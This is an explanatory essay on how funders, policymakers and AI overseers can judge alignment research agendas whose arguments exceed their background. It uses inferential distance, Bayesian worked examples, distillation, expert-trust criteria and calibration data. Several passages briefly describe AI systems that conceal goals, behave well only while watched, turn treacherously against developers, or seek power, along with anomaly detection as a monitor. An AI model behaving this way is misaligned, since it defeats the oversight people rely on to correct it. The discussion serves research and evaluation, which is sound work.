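# Evaluating a research agenda when its argument needs more background than the evaluator has

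## Why a sound argument can be out of reach of its evaluator

A research agenda is a programme of connected research questions, together with a claim about why answering them would matter. Researchers write agendas to win money, staff or permission from an evaluator, who may be a funder, a policymaker, a peer reviewer, or the person or AI model overseeing another AI's work. Evaluators often know far less about the subject than the people they judge. This is a difficulty in every specialised science, but it is acute in AI alignment. *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (Christiano, 2022) defines alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. Much alignment research concerns AI systems more capable than any that exist when the work begins, so the evaluator cannot simply test whether the product works and has to judge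 an argument, which may be long.

The length that matters in an argument is its inferential distance, the number of steps between what the evaluator already accepts and the claim they are asked to accept. The term comes from *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit known for abstract mathematical work on agents. Yudkowsky wanted to explain why scientists have so much trouble talking to lay audiences, or even to scientists from other disciplines. He argued that everyone in a band of hunter-gatherers shares the same background, so someone who finds an oasis need not explain what an oasis is or why water is good to drink. In his account, people who evolved in such bands expect to be one step away from their listeners, and they take a person who asserts something without visible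 support for a liar or a fool. The evolutionary explanation is speculation, but even without it, the observation stands that people explaining a subject usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more.

### Time, stakes and knowledge

Evaluators differ in how much missing background they can make up. A foundation can spread its money over many agendas and survive several bad choices, but it has few hours for each application. Some funders are domain experts whose own work is close to the subject of the proposal. They have less background to learn, but they also bring their own opinions. In *AI alignment topics*, a note on what he wanted to fund, Christiano told applicants to expect a bias towards topics he considered important.

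Policymakers have even less time. Leticia García Martínez, a policy advisor at the campaign group ControlAI, briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that some 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot. A member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, so hardly anyone in the office can read up on the subject. A briefing lasted 45 minutes. One in three of the lawmakers then publicly backed a campaign statement that acknowledged a risk of human extinction from AI and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. These are an advocacy group's own figures and don't measure how much of the argument the signatories followed, but they show how little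 time a lawmaker may have before making a public commitment. Policymakers must also defend their decisions to constituents in their own words, which favours arguments short enough to repeat.

Whoever oversees an AI system may face the same choice many times a day. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher quoted above, gives the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics its overseer cannot follow. The overseer can approve the design and wait for the results, or refuse everything they do not understand and give up what the AI could have achieved with those ideas. A funder can usually assume that an applicant wants the research to succeed, but an overseer cannot assume the same of the AI.

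### Facts, concepts and judgement

What stands between an evaluator and a conclusion is of three kinds, and they differ greatly in price.

Missing facts are easy to supply. An evaluator may not know, for instance, that developers of self-driving cars can collect data on what happened on the road and check the system's answers against it. One sentence with a reference is enough to explain this, and the evaluator can use the fact without learning anything else.

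Missing concepts take longer to teach, because they build on one another. García Martínez encountered the assumption that an AI system must be conscious or evil before it can scheme against its developers. A flat denial takes five seconds but gives the listener nothing to reason with. To see why the assumption is wrong, the listener must first understand what it means for a system to pursue a goal, then that training can give it a goal its developer did not intend, and then that such a system might achieve that goal better by departing from its developer's plan. Each idea can be taught, but they have to come in order. Courses and textbooks routinely close gaps like this one over hours or weeks.

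An evaluator can also lack judgement, meaning a sense of which problem to attack first, which simplifications do no harm, and how much weight a consideration deserves. In Yudkowsky's example, a biologist can justify evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because the physicist has absorbed a history, from Newton to Einstein, in which simple theories kept succeeding. Someone without that history understands every word but finds the point only mildly interesting. This listener has the facts and almost all the concepts, but lacks a sense of how much simplicity should count, which the biologist cannot supply by insisting. Yudkowsky warns that a speaker who puts more weight on an argument than the audience thinks it deserves just looks crazy.

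This gap may never close, for two reasons. First, experts cannot put all of their judgement into words; the philosopher Michael Polanyi called this part of their skill tacit knowledge. Second, an evaluator who acquires it as the experts did, through years of practice, also takes on the field's habits and loyalties and can no longer give an outsider's verdict. In alignment, it is also unclear whose judgement the evaluator should acquire. *Disagreements about alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that researchers in the field may themselves disagree about which agendas could work at all. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a research landscape so opaque that even young researchers seeking a career in it found it difficult to enter.

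### Twenty steps and a two-hour review

Suppose the argument for an agenda has 20 steps and the evaluator already accepts 8 of them, leaving an inferential distance of 12. If each remaining step takes two hours to explain and absorb, covering them all takes 24 hours, or three working days. An evaluator who has set aside two hours for the review can cover only one step.

Now suppose that somebody finds the 24 hours. The evaluator grasps each step with probability 0.9, which is generous for unfamiliar material, and needs all 12 to reach the conclusion. If the steps are independent, the probability of following the whole argument is

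0.9^12 ≈ 0.28.

An evaluator who accepts only arguments they have followed to the end will therefore reject a sound agenda about 72% of the time. To have a 50% chance of following the whole argument, they would have to grasp each step with probability 0.944, and for a 90% chance, with probability 0.991. Reducing the number of missing steps helps more. With 6 steps missing, the time needed falls to 12 hours and the chance of following everything rises to 0.53. A domain expert who already accepts 18 of the 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.81, but still needs 4 hours, twice the length of the review.

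The calculation is crude. Steps are seldom independent, since one missing concept can keep the evaluator from following several of them, so the chance of following everything lies somewhere between 0.28 and 0.9. The flat estimate of two hours is reasonable for a concept, too high for a fact, and meaningless for a step that rests on judgement, where no number of hours may be enough. The 0.28 describes the evaluator's understanding and has no bearing on whether the 20 steps are true.

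The evaluator also cannot easily tell whether they have failed to understand a step or the argument has a hole, because in both cases the conclusion does not follow from what they have understood. The researcher will say that the evaluator lacks background, but a researcher whose argument had a hole would say the same.

### Which steps must everyone share?

People in the same field have this problem with each other too. The 2018 post *Field-Building and Deep Models* is a dialogue between two composite characters who disagree about how the field of AI alignment should grow. Albert wants it to grow quickly and worries that its organisations hire people like those they already have. Ben wants it to grow slowly because he thinks a team makes progress only if its members share "deep models", detailed working pictures of the problem. He compares the field to a startup. Founders who study a new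 domain closely, he argues, end up ten or more steps away from everyone else and make thousands of decisions from that position, so a co-founder has to share at least 90% of their models.

A commenter turned this into a question about evaluation by asking what baseline of inferential distance every alignment organisation should have covered. Its people might need to have absorbed a whole way of thinking about security or read Yudkowsky's collected essays, or one book on superintelligence might be enough. The commenter saw that pressing Ben to justify his own high baseline would not settle the question, because he might have nothing better to offer than "the combined model built through years of thinking, reading, trying and discussing".

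The reply accepted that such a model may be hard to communicate fully, as with experts in chess, economics or management, but argued that outsiders can still examine it. They can probe its general structure, check whether it is consistent, and see whether it yields new predictions. They can also ask for examples of steps that a research path must get right, and how the expert came to believe this about them. The reply compared this to a startup that must get 20 steps right in a row. Perhaps 10 are general skills that every startup needs, such as hiring and interviewing users, and the other 10 are specific to its product. An accelerator should insist on the general 10 and welcome variety in the rest.

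These probes are promising for an evaluator with two hours, because none of them requires learning all the background. But they are weaker than they look, since a false theory can be consistent, and predictions, the best of the tests, take time to resolve. The reply's example of success was a work of fiction. Yudkowsky never fully explained how to write it, yet he predictably produced something surprising and valuable. Readers can judge a novel soon after it appears, whereas an agenda about future AI systems may yield nothing checkable before the next funding decision. The example is also a single case, picked after it had succeeded.

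The thread shows that even the probing is hard. The person replying did not know whether Christiano's agenda and MIRI's shared 10, 50 or 90% of their steps, and promised a guess at the shared fundamentals. The post that followed was on a neighbouring subject, how to make plans for reducing the risk from AI. Informed disagreement and missing background can also produce the same verdict. Another commenter brought up Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who favours work on machines that are uncertain about human values. The commenter wrote that Russell might have understood MIRI's models thoroughly and still have disagreed, but that it was unclear how anyone would find out.

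### A sensible verdict on the wrong agenda

Distance can also mislead an evaluator who notices no gap. Stephen Casper, who works mainly on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), replied to Christiano's 2022 post by urging safety researchers to engage more with present-day applications such as self-driving cars. In a comment, Christiano agreed with most of Casper's reply but explained why he did not want people to judge his own work on that basis.

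Christiano's example was mechanistic anomaly detection, which he was studying at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Filan (2023), introducing an interview on it, describes it as an attempt to detect strange things happening inside a neural network, in the hope that they give warning of a "treacherous turn", when a system that has behaved well begins to act against its developers. An engineer who hears "anomaly detection" will think of a car meeting an unfamiliar obstacle. Christiano wrote that many of his technical decisions look very weird to a reviewer with that reading, and that trying to satisfy such a reviewer would push the research in an unhealthy direction. He was equally wary that the same confusion might win him supporters for reasons he regarded as "kind of dishonest".

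Casper asked why a tool that works on a superintelligent system would not also work on a car. Christiano had two problems in mind. An AI might understand the world in a way quite foreign to people, and answer questions by predicting what a human would say instead of reporting what is true. It might also recognise that it is being tested, and behave differently once it believes it is free to act. Neither problem is pressing for cars, where developers can collect the true answers. Christiano had chosen a theoretical approach because these problems might be hard to study in real systems until shortly before they became catastrophic. He conceded that someone who took the agenda for an attempt to make existing models reliable should ask why the researchers did not simply investigate which failures matter most and fix those.

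That concession makes the case instructive, because the imagined reviewer reasons well but doesn't know which failures the work is meant to address, and so reaches a verdict that is right only for an agenda nobody has proposed. Even after Casper was given this missing premise, he still expected any method good at finding hidden misbehaviour to help with cars too, since a misaligned model is a model with a bug. He works in a neighbouring specialty and got the explanation from its source, so this may well be real disagreement. A funder reading the exchange would have trouble telling whether he disagreed with the argument or still lacked the background to follow it.

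### When refusing to be persuaded is rational

There is a good case that evaluators are often right not to accept the conclusion of an argument they can't fault, and Scott Alexander (2013), a psychiatrist and blogger, makes it in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend in business had complained to him that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, because they would not accept the conclusion of a valid argument when shown one. Alexander came to think that they were often wise. He had once read books of crank ancient history and found them obviously right, then found the rebuttals obviously right, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. Other cranks, just as persuasive, held theories that contradicted the first ones. He concluded that in this field, feeling convinced by an argument was no evidence that it was right, and he went back to believing the professors.

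Bayes' rule gives the reasoning exactly. When an evaluator finds an argument convincing, the odds that its conclusion is true change by one factor:

new odds = old odds × P(convincing if true) / P(convincing if false).

Suppose the evaluator starts by giving an agenda's central claim a 5% chance. If true claims of this kind convince them 90% of the time and false ones 80% of the time, being convinced multiplies the odds by only 1.125, so a thoroughly convincing presentation moves them from 5% to about 5.6%. If false claims convinced them only 10% of the time, the same presentation would move them to 32%. False claims convince evaluators more often when the argument is further from what they know, because over 12 unfamiliar steps a false argument can be as long and as fluent as a true one, and the evaluator cannot independently check any of the steps.

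An evaluator who always falls back on the accepted view will reject every correct agenda that starts outside it. A funder can't abstain either, because the money goes somewhere, and it will tend to go to work with a short argument whether or not that work matters more. Alexander kept this policy mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. Evaluators who stop judging the argument can still judge the people who make it, but they then face what the philosopher Alvin Goldman called the novice/expert problem of choosing between experts without being one. They can also ask for a more legible argument, one they can understand and check with the knowledge they have. They need to be able to check it, because a rewrite that only makes the argument easier to believe raises the top and the bottom of the fraction together, and the evaluator is right to stay at 5%.

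## Making an agenda understandable to outsiders, and what that costs

Authors can make an agenda easier for outsiders to understand by explaining the ideas better, stating how the work should lead to a good outcome, finding a small problem that contains the difficulty, or running an experiment in which the difficulty occurs. Each method removes different steps from the argument and leaves others in place. Trying to be understood can also change what authors work on.

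### Paying off research debt

In *Research Debt* (2017), Chris Olah and Shan Carter compare a research field to a mountain that each generation makes taller. Newcomers expect a hard climb and take pride in it, they argue, but much of the difficulty comes from ideas that nobody has yet digested, explained well or given a good notation. Olah and Carter call this backlog research debt, and they call the work of clearing it distillation.

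Suppose N researchers want to follow each other's work. Each writes one explanation and reads everyone else's, so the effort per person is roughly

a + bN,

where a is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and b the effort of understanding one colleague's. More work on a lowers b, which counts N times. Olah's blog posts had over 100,000 readers on average, so saving each reader one second saves about 28 hours in total. An agenda under review has far fewer readers. If distilling it takes the author 100 hours and saves each evaluator 10, it needs ten evaluators to break even on time. It therefore makes sense to distil once, and well, the steps that many agendas share, such as why an AI might behave well only while someone is watching, and to let each author explain only what is peculiar to their own work.

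Few people distill research in this way. Olah and Carter blame this mostly on the lack of a career path, since colleagues do not count distillation as a real contribution, though they also mention researchers who want their work to look difficult. A researcher cannot hand the job to a less skilled writer, because a good explanation often transforms the idea, which can take as much understanding as finding it did. Olah and others founded the journal *Distill* to publish such work. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) attributes the need for the journal to how quickly machine learning was producing new methods without authoritative sources to explain them.

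Distillation helps when an evaluator lacks the concepts an argument uses. A better abstraction may merge several steps into one, and a clearer account makes each remaining step easier to grasp. The evaluator in the earlier example, who is 12 steps short and grasps each with probability 0.9, has a 0.28 chance of following everything. If distillation halves the time per step to one hour and raises the probability to 0.97, that chance rises to 0.69, but the reading still takes 12 hours, six times the length of the review. Distillation also doesn't help with steps that rest on judgement, and it doesn't make a false premise true. Olah and Carter say that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it well themselves. An evaluator can treat repeated failures to distil an argument as evidence of a problem with it, though this is weak evidence as long as hardly anybody tries.

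### Theories of change, toy problems and demonstrations

A theory of change is an account of how research will lead to the outcome that makes it worth funding. A researcher gave a short one in a comment on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), an essay by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk. The researcher wanted to work out how AI companies will most likely attempt alignment and how that attempt will most likely go wrong, then explain this clearly enough that the companies avoid the mistake. Judging the first two parts takes technical knowledge. The last part depends on how companies respond to warnings, which a policymaker who has dealt with AI companies may judge better than the researcher can.

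A theory of change, like an argument map, breaks a conclusion into parts that people can dispute separately. It doesn't shorten the technical argument, but it spares the evaluator from guessing what the work is for, which the imaginary reviewer of Christiano's anomaly detection work got wrong.

Toy problems shorten the technical explanation an outsider needs. For example, Goodhart's law is that a measure which tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, explains it with a runner who puts on running shoes for every run and at no other time, so the number of times the shoes go on equals the number of runs. But someone trying to maximise that number will spend the day putting the shoes on and taking them off. A listener who knows no machine learning gets the point in half a minute, but still lacks a reason to think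 that a real AI system resembles the runner in the respects that matter. Whether it does is often a matter of judgement, and a vivid example makes it easy to forget that this judgement is needed. A solution that works on the toy problem may also fail on the real one because the two differ in those respects.

A demonstration lets an evaluator see that something can happen without following the argument that it can. Safety researchers use the name "model organism" for an AI model that they have deliberately trained to have a flaw, after the flies and mice that biologists study. If an evaluator doubts that a model can conceal a goal, one model that does so proves that it can, and the evaluator needs no theory of why. The demonstration doesn't establish whether the flaw would arise in a model that nobody had trained to have it, or whether more capable systems will behave in the same way. The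 method also works only for flaws that existing systems can have, so researchers can't yet use it for a problem that would appear only in later systems.

### Arguments that look like bad science

Demonstrations appeal to outsiders partly because they look like science. Shimi argued in 2021 that expecting alignment research to look like science leads people to misread much of it. Scientists build a model, derive a prediction and test it, while engineers try something, see how it fails and try again. Both methods are hard to apply to systems that don't exist yet, and with a dangerous system there may be only one try. Researchers therefore look for other ways to gain knowledge, and Shimi found many of their arguments easiest to understand by comparing them to arguments in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and with what resources.

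One of Shimi's examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and keep itself running, because both help with almost any goal. An outsider is likely to ask which AI has done this, or to name a harmless goal and consider the claim refuted. Shimi compares the claim to the explanation of why the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving optimisation problems, is fast in practice even though its running time grows exponentially on the worst inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng averaged the running time over small random changes to the input and found that the bad inputs are like thin peaks in a flat landscape, so a small change to the input leads off them.

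Alex Turner and colleagues proved a similar result about goals. They took a goal, shuffled which outcomes it rewards in every possible way, and showed that in environments with certain symmetries most of the shuffled versions favour seeking power. Harmless goals exist, but they are a minority, so naming one does not refute the claim. A stronger objection would be that developers choose goals in a way that finds the harmless ones, or that they choose from a smaller set in which harmless goals are common.

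In another of Shimi's examples, a critic objects that Goodhart's law assumes there is some fixed thing people truly want, whereas people's wants change. A computer scientist would compare the difficulty of hitting a fixed target with that of hitting a moving one. If the fixed target is hard to hit, the moving one should be at least as hard, just as somebody who cannot run 5 km cannot run a marathon. The critic should dispute that comparison, which is open to debate, instead of the existence of fixed values.

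Shimi treats Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a system of any level of competence could have almost any goal, as a barrier. Computer scientists have proved that certain techniques cannot by themselves settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. They call these results barriers and use them to spot hopeless proofs early. The orthogonality thesis can be used in the same way to reject any argument that a very intelligent AI would have good values just because it is intelligent. Some goals may require a minimum of competence, which would make the thesis false as literally stated, but it would still rule out those arguments.

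The alignment arguments are less secure than the computer science results they resemble. Computer scientists prove their barriers, while Bostrom argues informally and Turner's theorems hold for idealised environments. The evaluator still has to decide whether each argument works, but an author can tell them in one sentence what kind of argument it is, and knowing this affects which objections are worth raising. Shimi also warns against the reverse mistake of assuming that work is valuable for alignment because it includes experiments. Better AI models have made more experiments possible since he wrote, but researchers still need an argument for applying the results to later models.

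### When experts start to reason like outsiders

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that requiring experts to justify their actions to non-experts changes the work as well as its presentation. Non-experts can't assess many of the experts' actual reasons, because the reasoning is technical or rests on tacit knowledge. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that outsiders can assess, and in his view this pressure distorts what they say and do.

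Nguyen distinguishes degrees of distortion that apply easily to research funding. Under deception, researchers pursue the project they believe in and invent a presentable reason for it, such as a near-term application they don't care about. Under limitation, they drop every project that has no near-term application, but choose among the rest by their own judgement. Under guidance, they choose the project with the best near-term application and no longer use their expertise to choose the goal. Guidance is what Christiano fears would happen to his research if he tried to satisfy the wrong reviewers.

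Nguyen draws his evidence from historians and sociologists. The US Army Corps of Engineers weighed many kinds of value in words for over a century. Then Congress began overseeing it directly, and members accused it of favouring some districts over others. The Corps turned to cost-benefit analysis, which outsiders could audit but which tends to neglect whatever has no price. When *US News & World Report* began ranking law schools, administrators at first weighed the ranking against other things they valued. Within a decade, most seem to have made a higher ranking their main goal.

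These cases all involve numbers that an overseer can check, and money often depends on them. A written explanation leaves a researcher more freedom than a ranking does, so it should cause slower drift. The cases also don't show how much favouritism or waste the numbers prevented. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and incompetence, and that outsiders can't easily tell an expert who is pursuing a subtle good from one who has gone wrong. He thinks oversight by fellow experts does the least harm, but it requires everyone else to trust those experts. A funder who takes his argument seriously would ask researchers for their real reasons, get help understanding them, and be wary of announcing in advance a criterion that any outsider can apply.

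### One text for different readers

Researchers who keep to their real reasons must still decide how much to simplify them. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, call this the expert/2-message problem. In their model, a competent and honest expert must choose between a complex, accurate message and a simple, inaccurate one, because sending both would look inconsistent. Readers differ in whether they can follow complex reasoning on the subject and whether they trust the expert.

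Under these rules, readers who trust the source accept the message, and readers who distrust the source ignore it. If readers notice that the message is inaccurate or fail to understand it, those who trust the source ignore it, and those who distrust the source reject it and become less favourable.

| Reader | Complex, accurate message | Simple, inaccurate message |
|---|---|---|
| Follows complex reasoning, trusts the source | accepts | ignores |
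| Follows complex reasoning, distrusts the source | ignores | rejects |
| Cannot follow it, trusts the source | ignores | accepts |
| Cannot follow it, distrusts the source | rejects | ignores |

If a message's net effect is the share of readers who accept it minus the share who reject it, the accurate message does better than the simple one exactly when more than half the readers can follow the reasoning. Trust doesn't affect which message does better, but it does affect whether either is worth sending. Suppose a share h of readers can follow the reasoning and a share t trust the source, independently of each other. The accurate message then has a net effect of h + t − 1, and the simple one has a net effect of t − h. With h = 0.3 and t = 0.2, these are −0.5 and −0.1, so the expert should send neither.

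Suppose three members of a ten-person funding board can follow the argument, and two of them trust the author. Five of the other seven also trust the author. The accurate version wins two members and loses two, while the simple but inaccurate version wins five and loses one, so by the model's count the author should send the simple version. That version would have no supporter who understands the subject. The model assumes that readers never talk to each other, but on a real board the lay members would probably ask the three who can follow the argument, all of whom would have noticed the inaccuracy.

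Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo suspect that simplifying in this way increases distrust of experts in the long run. Moore (2018) discusses experts who slightly distort the truth to lead a lay audience to the right conclusion, and points out that this stops working once they admit to it. It also works only if the audience already trusts them, and it is likely to damage experts who are under suspicion, as researchers with an unfamiliar agenda often are.

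A research proposal can open with a summary that is incomplete but true, then give the full argument and say which step its authors are least sure of. Readers who can't judge that step at least know what to ask somebody else. The model excludes this option because it treats every simple message as inaccurate. Its main example is public campaigns for wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, which often had to fit into a slogan.

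### Legible problems and the timing of deployment

Outsiders also understand some problems better than others, and Dai's November 2025 essay argues that this may make some good research harmful. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy one, while a problem they understand is visibly unsolved, but they won't hold back over a problem they don't understand. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that, for reducing the risk of human extinction, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is "almost as good as solving it".

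Suppose a legible problem will take six years to solve and an illegible one ten. Leaders who wait only for the legible problem to be solved will deploy in year six, four years too early. If extra funding solves it in four years, they will deploy six years too early. If somebody instead explains the illegible problem to them, they will wait until year ten. Dai expects problems that are illegible to leaders to be illegible to funders too, and therefore neglected. A funder who supports only what they can follow would then be helping to speed up deployment.

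The argument depends on leaders delaying deployment until the problems they understand are solved, and several commenters doubted that they would. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to force deployment even if leaders were shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. If competition forces deployment in year five regardless, the extra funding leaves the system with one unsolved problem instead of two, and explaining the other problem achieves nothing. Dai replied that one can replace "legible" with "actually likely to gate deployment" and keep the argument. The argument then still holds but applies to fewer problems, because much safety research isn't about the kind he says do delay a release, such as a model that helps with bioweapons on demand.

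Other commenters disagreed with the advice itself. One argued that problems become easier to solve as they become legible, because researchers can then demonstrate them in model organisms and test solutions, so the period just before AI becomes dangerous may be the best time to work on them. Dai's own example was the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was joining the AI company Anthropic. The same commenter thought that without Carlsmith, the company's specification of how its models should behave would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, shared Dai's unease but thought that work on legible problems often directly makes the illegible ones worse. His main example was training models on human feedback. Dai also records a reply, which he attributes to Christiano, that solving a legible problem can be a necessary step towards solving a less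 legible one.

The essay contained no example of an illegible problem, and readers repeatedly asked for one. Dai answered that if he named a problem that seemed real to him but was illegible to most people, they would either not understand it or dismiss it. That may well be true, but someone whose problems were imaginary could give the same answer. When pressed, he pointed to an earlier list, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, which includes the question of what an alignment proposal implies under different theories of what morality is. Days later he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025), which lists philosophical problems (such as the foundations of probability and decision theory), weaknesses in particular alignment proposals, and dangers from interactions between humans and AI. He reported that some had become more legible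 over the years, while others remained illegible to many important groups.

One reader of the catalogue proposed that the longer a problem has circulated without anyone being able to explain clearly how it would lead to catastrophe, the less likely it is to do so. This test is fair only if people have seriously tried to explain it, and the reader suggested recording how much time they spend trying.

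A commenter on the original essay sorted illegible problems by cause, which helps show what an author can do about each. Some problems affect only future systems, and a toy problem or demonstration may help with these. Some depend on a long chain of unfamiliar ideas and need distillation. Some are hard to see because people misunderstand existing systems, which a plain statement of the work's purpose may correct. Others are emotionally or politically inconvenient, and explanation can't change that.

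Dai felt somewhat hopeless about making his whole list understandable to outsiders, and put some of his remaining hope in future AI advisers. He also wondered whether it would be more effective to persuade decision-makers that there are probably important problems they cannot understand, so that they do not assume the problems they can understand are the only ones. A funder can accept this warning without following any of the arguments on Dai's list, but it does not help them decide which of the agendas they cannot follow to fund.

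## Judging the source: credentials, track record and advisory bodies

An evaluator who can't follow an argument can still ask how far to trust the person making it. That takes knowledge of people and institutions rather than the subject, and some of the checking fits into a two-hour review. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) responded to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman conceded that novices usually lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion, but argued that they may still have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons better than a rival's. He named five sources of evidence: the experts' performance in argument, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who are expert on the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

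Credentials, track record and advisory bodies work best in a large, old field with several rival schools. Research agendas often come from small, new fields. Such a field might have thirty researchers, most of whom trained in the same two groups and now apply to the same few funders.

### Performance in argument

Most premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check them. The novice can still watch experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the most likely explanation may be that the first knows more. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of expertise, but he warns against reading much into speed and polish, which a well-coached witness can also display.

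Others trust this test less. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later chapter with the same short title as Goldman's paper, gives the test almost no weight. He argues that a novice can count replies, but a quack can produce plenty of them, and only an expert can tell which ones are good.

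In the field of thirty people, everyone has heard the standard objections for years and has answers ready. An outside critic, who doesn't know the vocabulary, will look slow and confused even when the objection is sound. The evaluator would learn more from seeing how the researchers handle an objection that is new to them, though finding one may take outside help.

### Ten experts who agree

Bayes' rule, which earlier showed how little a convincing argument may prove, also gives the weight of an expert's opinion. An expert who is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions endorses a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, so an endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

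0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

If one expert's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, an evaluator who starts at 5% moves to 17%. If ten such experts independently endorse the claim, the odds are multiplied by 4^10, or about a million, and the evaluator should be almost certain.

Now suppose that nine of the ten merely follow the first. Goldman shows that, once the first expert has endorsed the claim, a second endorsement multiplies the odds by

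P(second endorses if the claim is true) / P(second endorses if it is false),

where both probabilities take the first endorsement as given. A blind follower endorses the claim in either case, so the factor is 1. The follower need not be blind, either. Someone who repeats the first expert's opinion only 40% of the time, but just as often when it is wrong as when it is right, also contributes a factor of 1. Nine followers therefore leave the total at 4 and the evaluator at 17%.

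Real colleagues fall somewhere in between. Suppose each of the nine, judging separately, agrees with the first expert 95% of the time when the first is right and 85% of the time when the first is wrong. Each agreement multiplies the odds by 1.12, and all ten experts together multiply them by about 11, which is less than two independent experts would. The evaluator's probability rises to 36%.

Head counts can therefore mislead when experts disagree. Three independent critics, with a combined factor of 64, outweigh an expert with nine followers. Goldman's example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. The weight of an endorsement depends on how the expert reached it. According to Goldman, it counts for something if the expert has separate evidence, such as another experiment, or has taken the first expert's reasons, looked for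 objections the first had not considered, and found that none succeeded.

When experts share their training, unanimous agreement among them can be weaker evidence than a single endorsement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the two founding groups teach the claim so firmly that all their students endorse it whether or not it is true, and that otherwise the students judge independently and are each right 80% of the time. One student's endorsement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 2.9, but ten unanimous endorsements multiply them by only 2.0. Ten students judging independently would all endorse a true claim only 11% of the time, so when all ten do, their training becomes a likely explanation. Recruitment has a similar effect, because people who find a field's founding claim implausible seldom join it. The thirty researchers' agreement that their field is important is therefore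 weak evidence that it is. Their agreement on a narrower question that they have argued about with each other is stronger evidence.

### Appraisals and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. An institution certifies trainees once they master the methods it considers fundamental and accept what it regards as the basic facts. A doctorate from one of the two founding groups therefore mostly reflects the founders' opinion of their own methods. Goldman also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was doubtful despite their many credentials.

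An appraiser from outside the field is more independent but knows less about it. Funders do rely on such people. For example, an outside expert's praise helped persuade Open Philanthropy to make a larger grant to MIRI in 2017. But the evaluator still has to choose the appraiser, which raises the same problem of judging without enough background, and research on reviewers' accuracy gives little reason to rely on just one.

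A policymaker who recognises a researcher from television has learnt very little about whether that researcher is reliable. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) describes reporters on a deadline ringing experts whose names they already know. Experts and news outlets gain authority from each other, experts by appearing in the news and outlets by quoting them.

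Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may arise because the companies chose which drugs to have analysed, but it is large enough to justify checking who funded the research.

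In a small field, researchers usually share the same interest. All thirty need funders to believe that the subject matters, so comparing their interests doesn't help to choose between them. Goldman worried most about this kind of shared bias, because a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders when it competes with neighbouring fields for money. Critics in those fields have the opposite bias. When a researcher tells a funder that their own agenda will probably fail, or that a rival's is better, they are speaking against their interest, and their judgment deserves more weight.

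### Track record

Goldman considered track record perhaps the best of the five. A novice cannot check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130 today, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can. If someone is repeatedly right about such things when many answers were possible, luck is a poor explanation. Experts who have passed this test can then vouch for their students and for other experts.

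The chain needs a first link, and a new field may not have one. Its founders may have an excellent record in an older subject, but that is only partial evidence about the new one. Grundmann adds that many disciplines, such as history, mathematics and philosophy, make few predictions of this kind, and that when scientists do test a prediction, laypeople often can't understand the results.

Funders can keep their own track record to find out how well they judge the people they fund. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, began recording numerical forecasts about its decisions in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Prieto (2022) reports in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that the funder's staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022 and scored 743 of them as true or false.

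| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–100% | 49 | 80% |

This is good calibration, meaning that events happened about as often as the forecasters expected. They did worst when most confident, with only five of the eight forecasts above 90% coming true. A reader commented on Open Philanthropy's post that the small errors at both ends of the scale leaned towards overconfidence. Prieto ran further tests and found some evidence that the reader was right.

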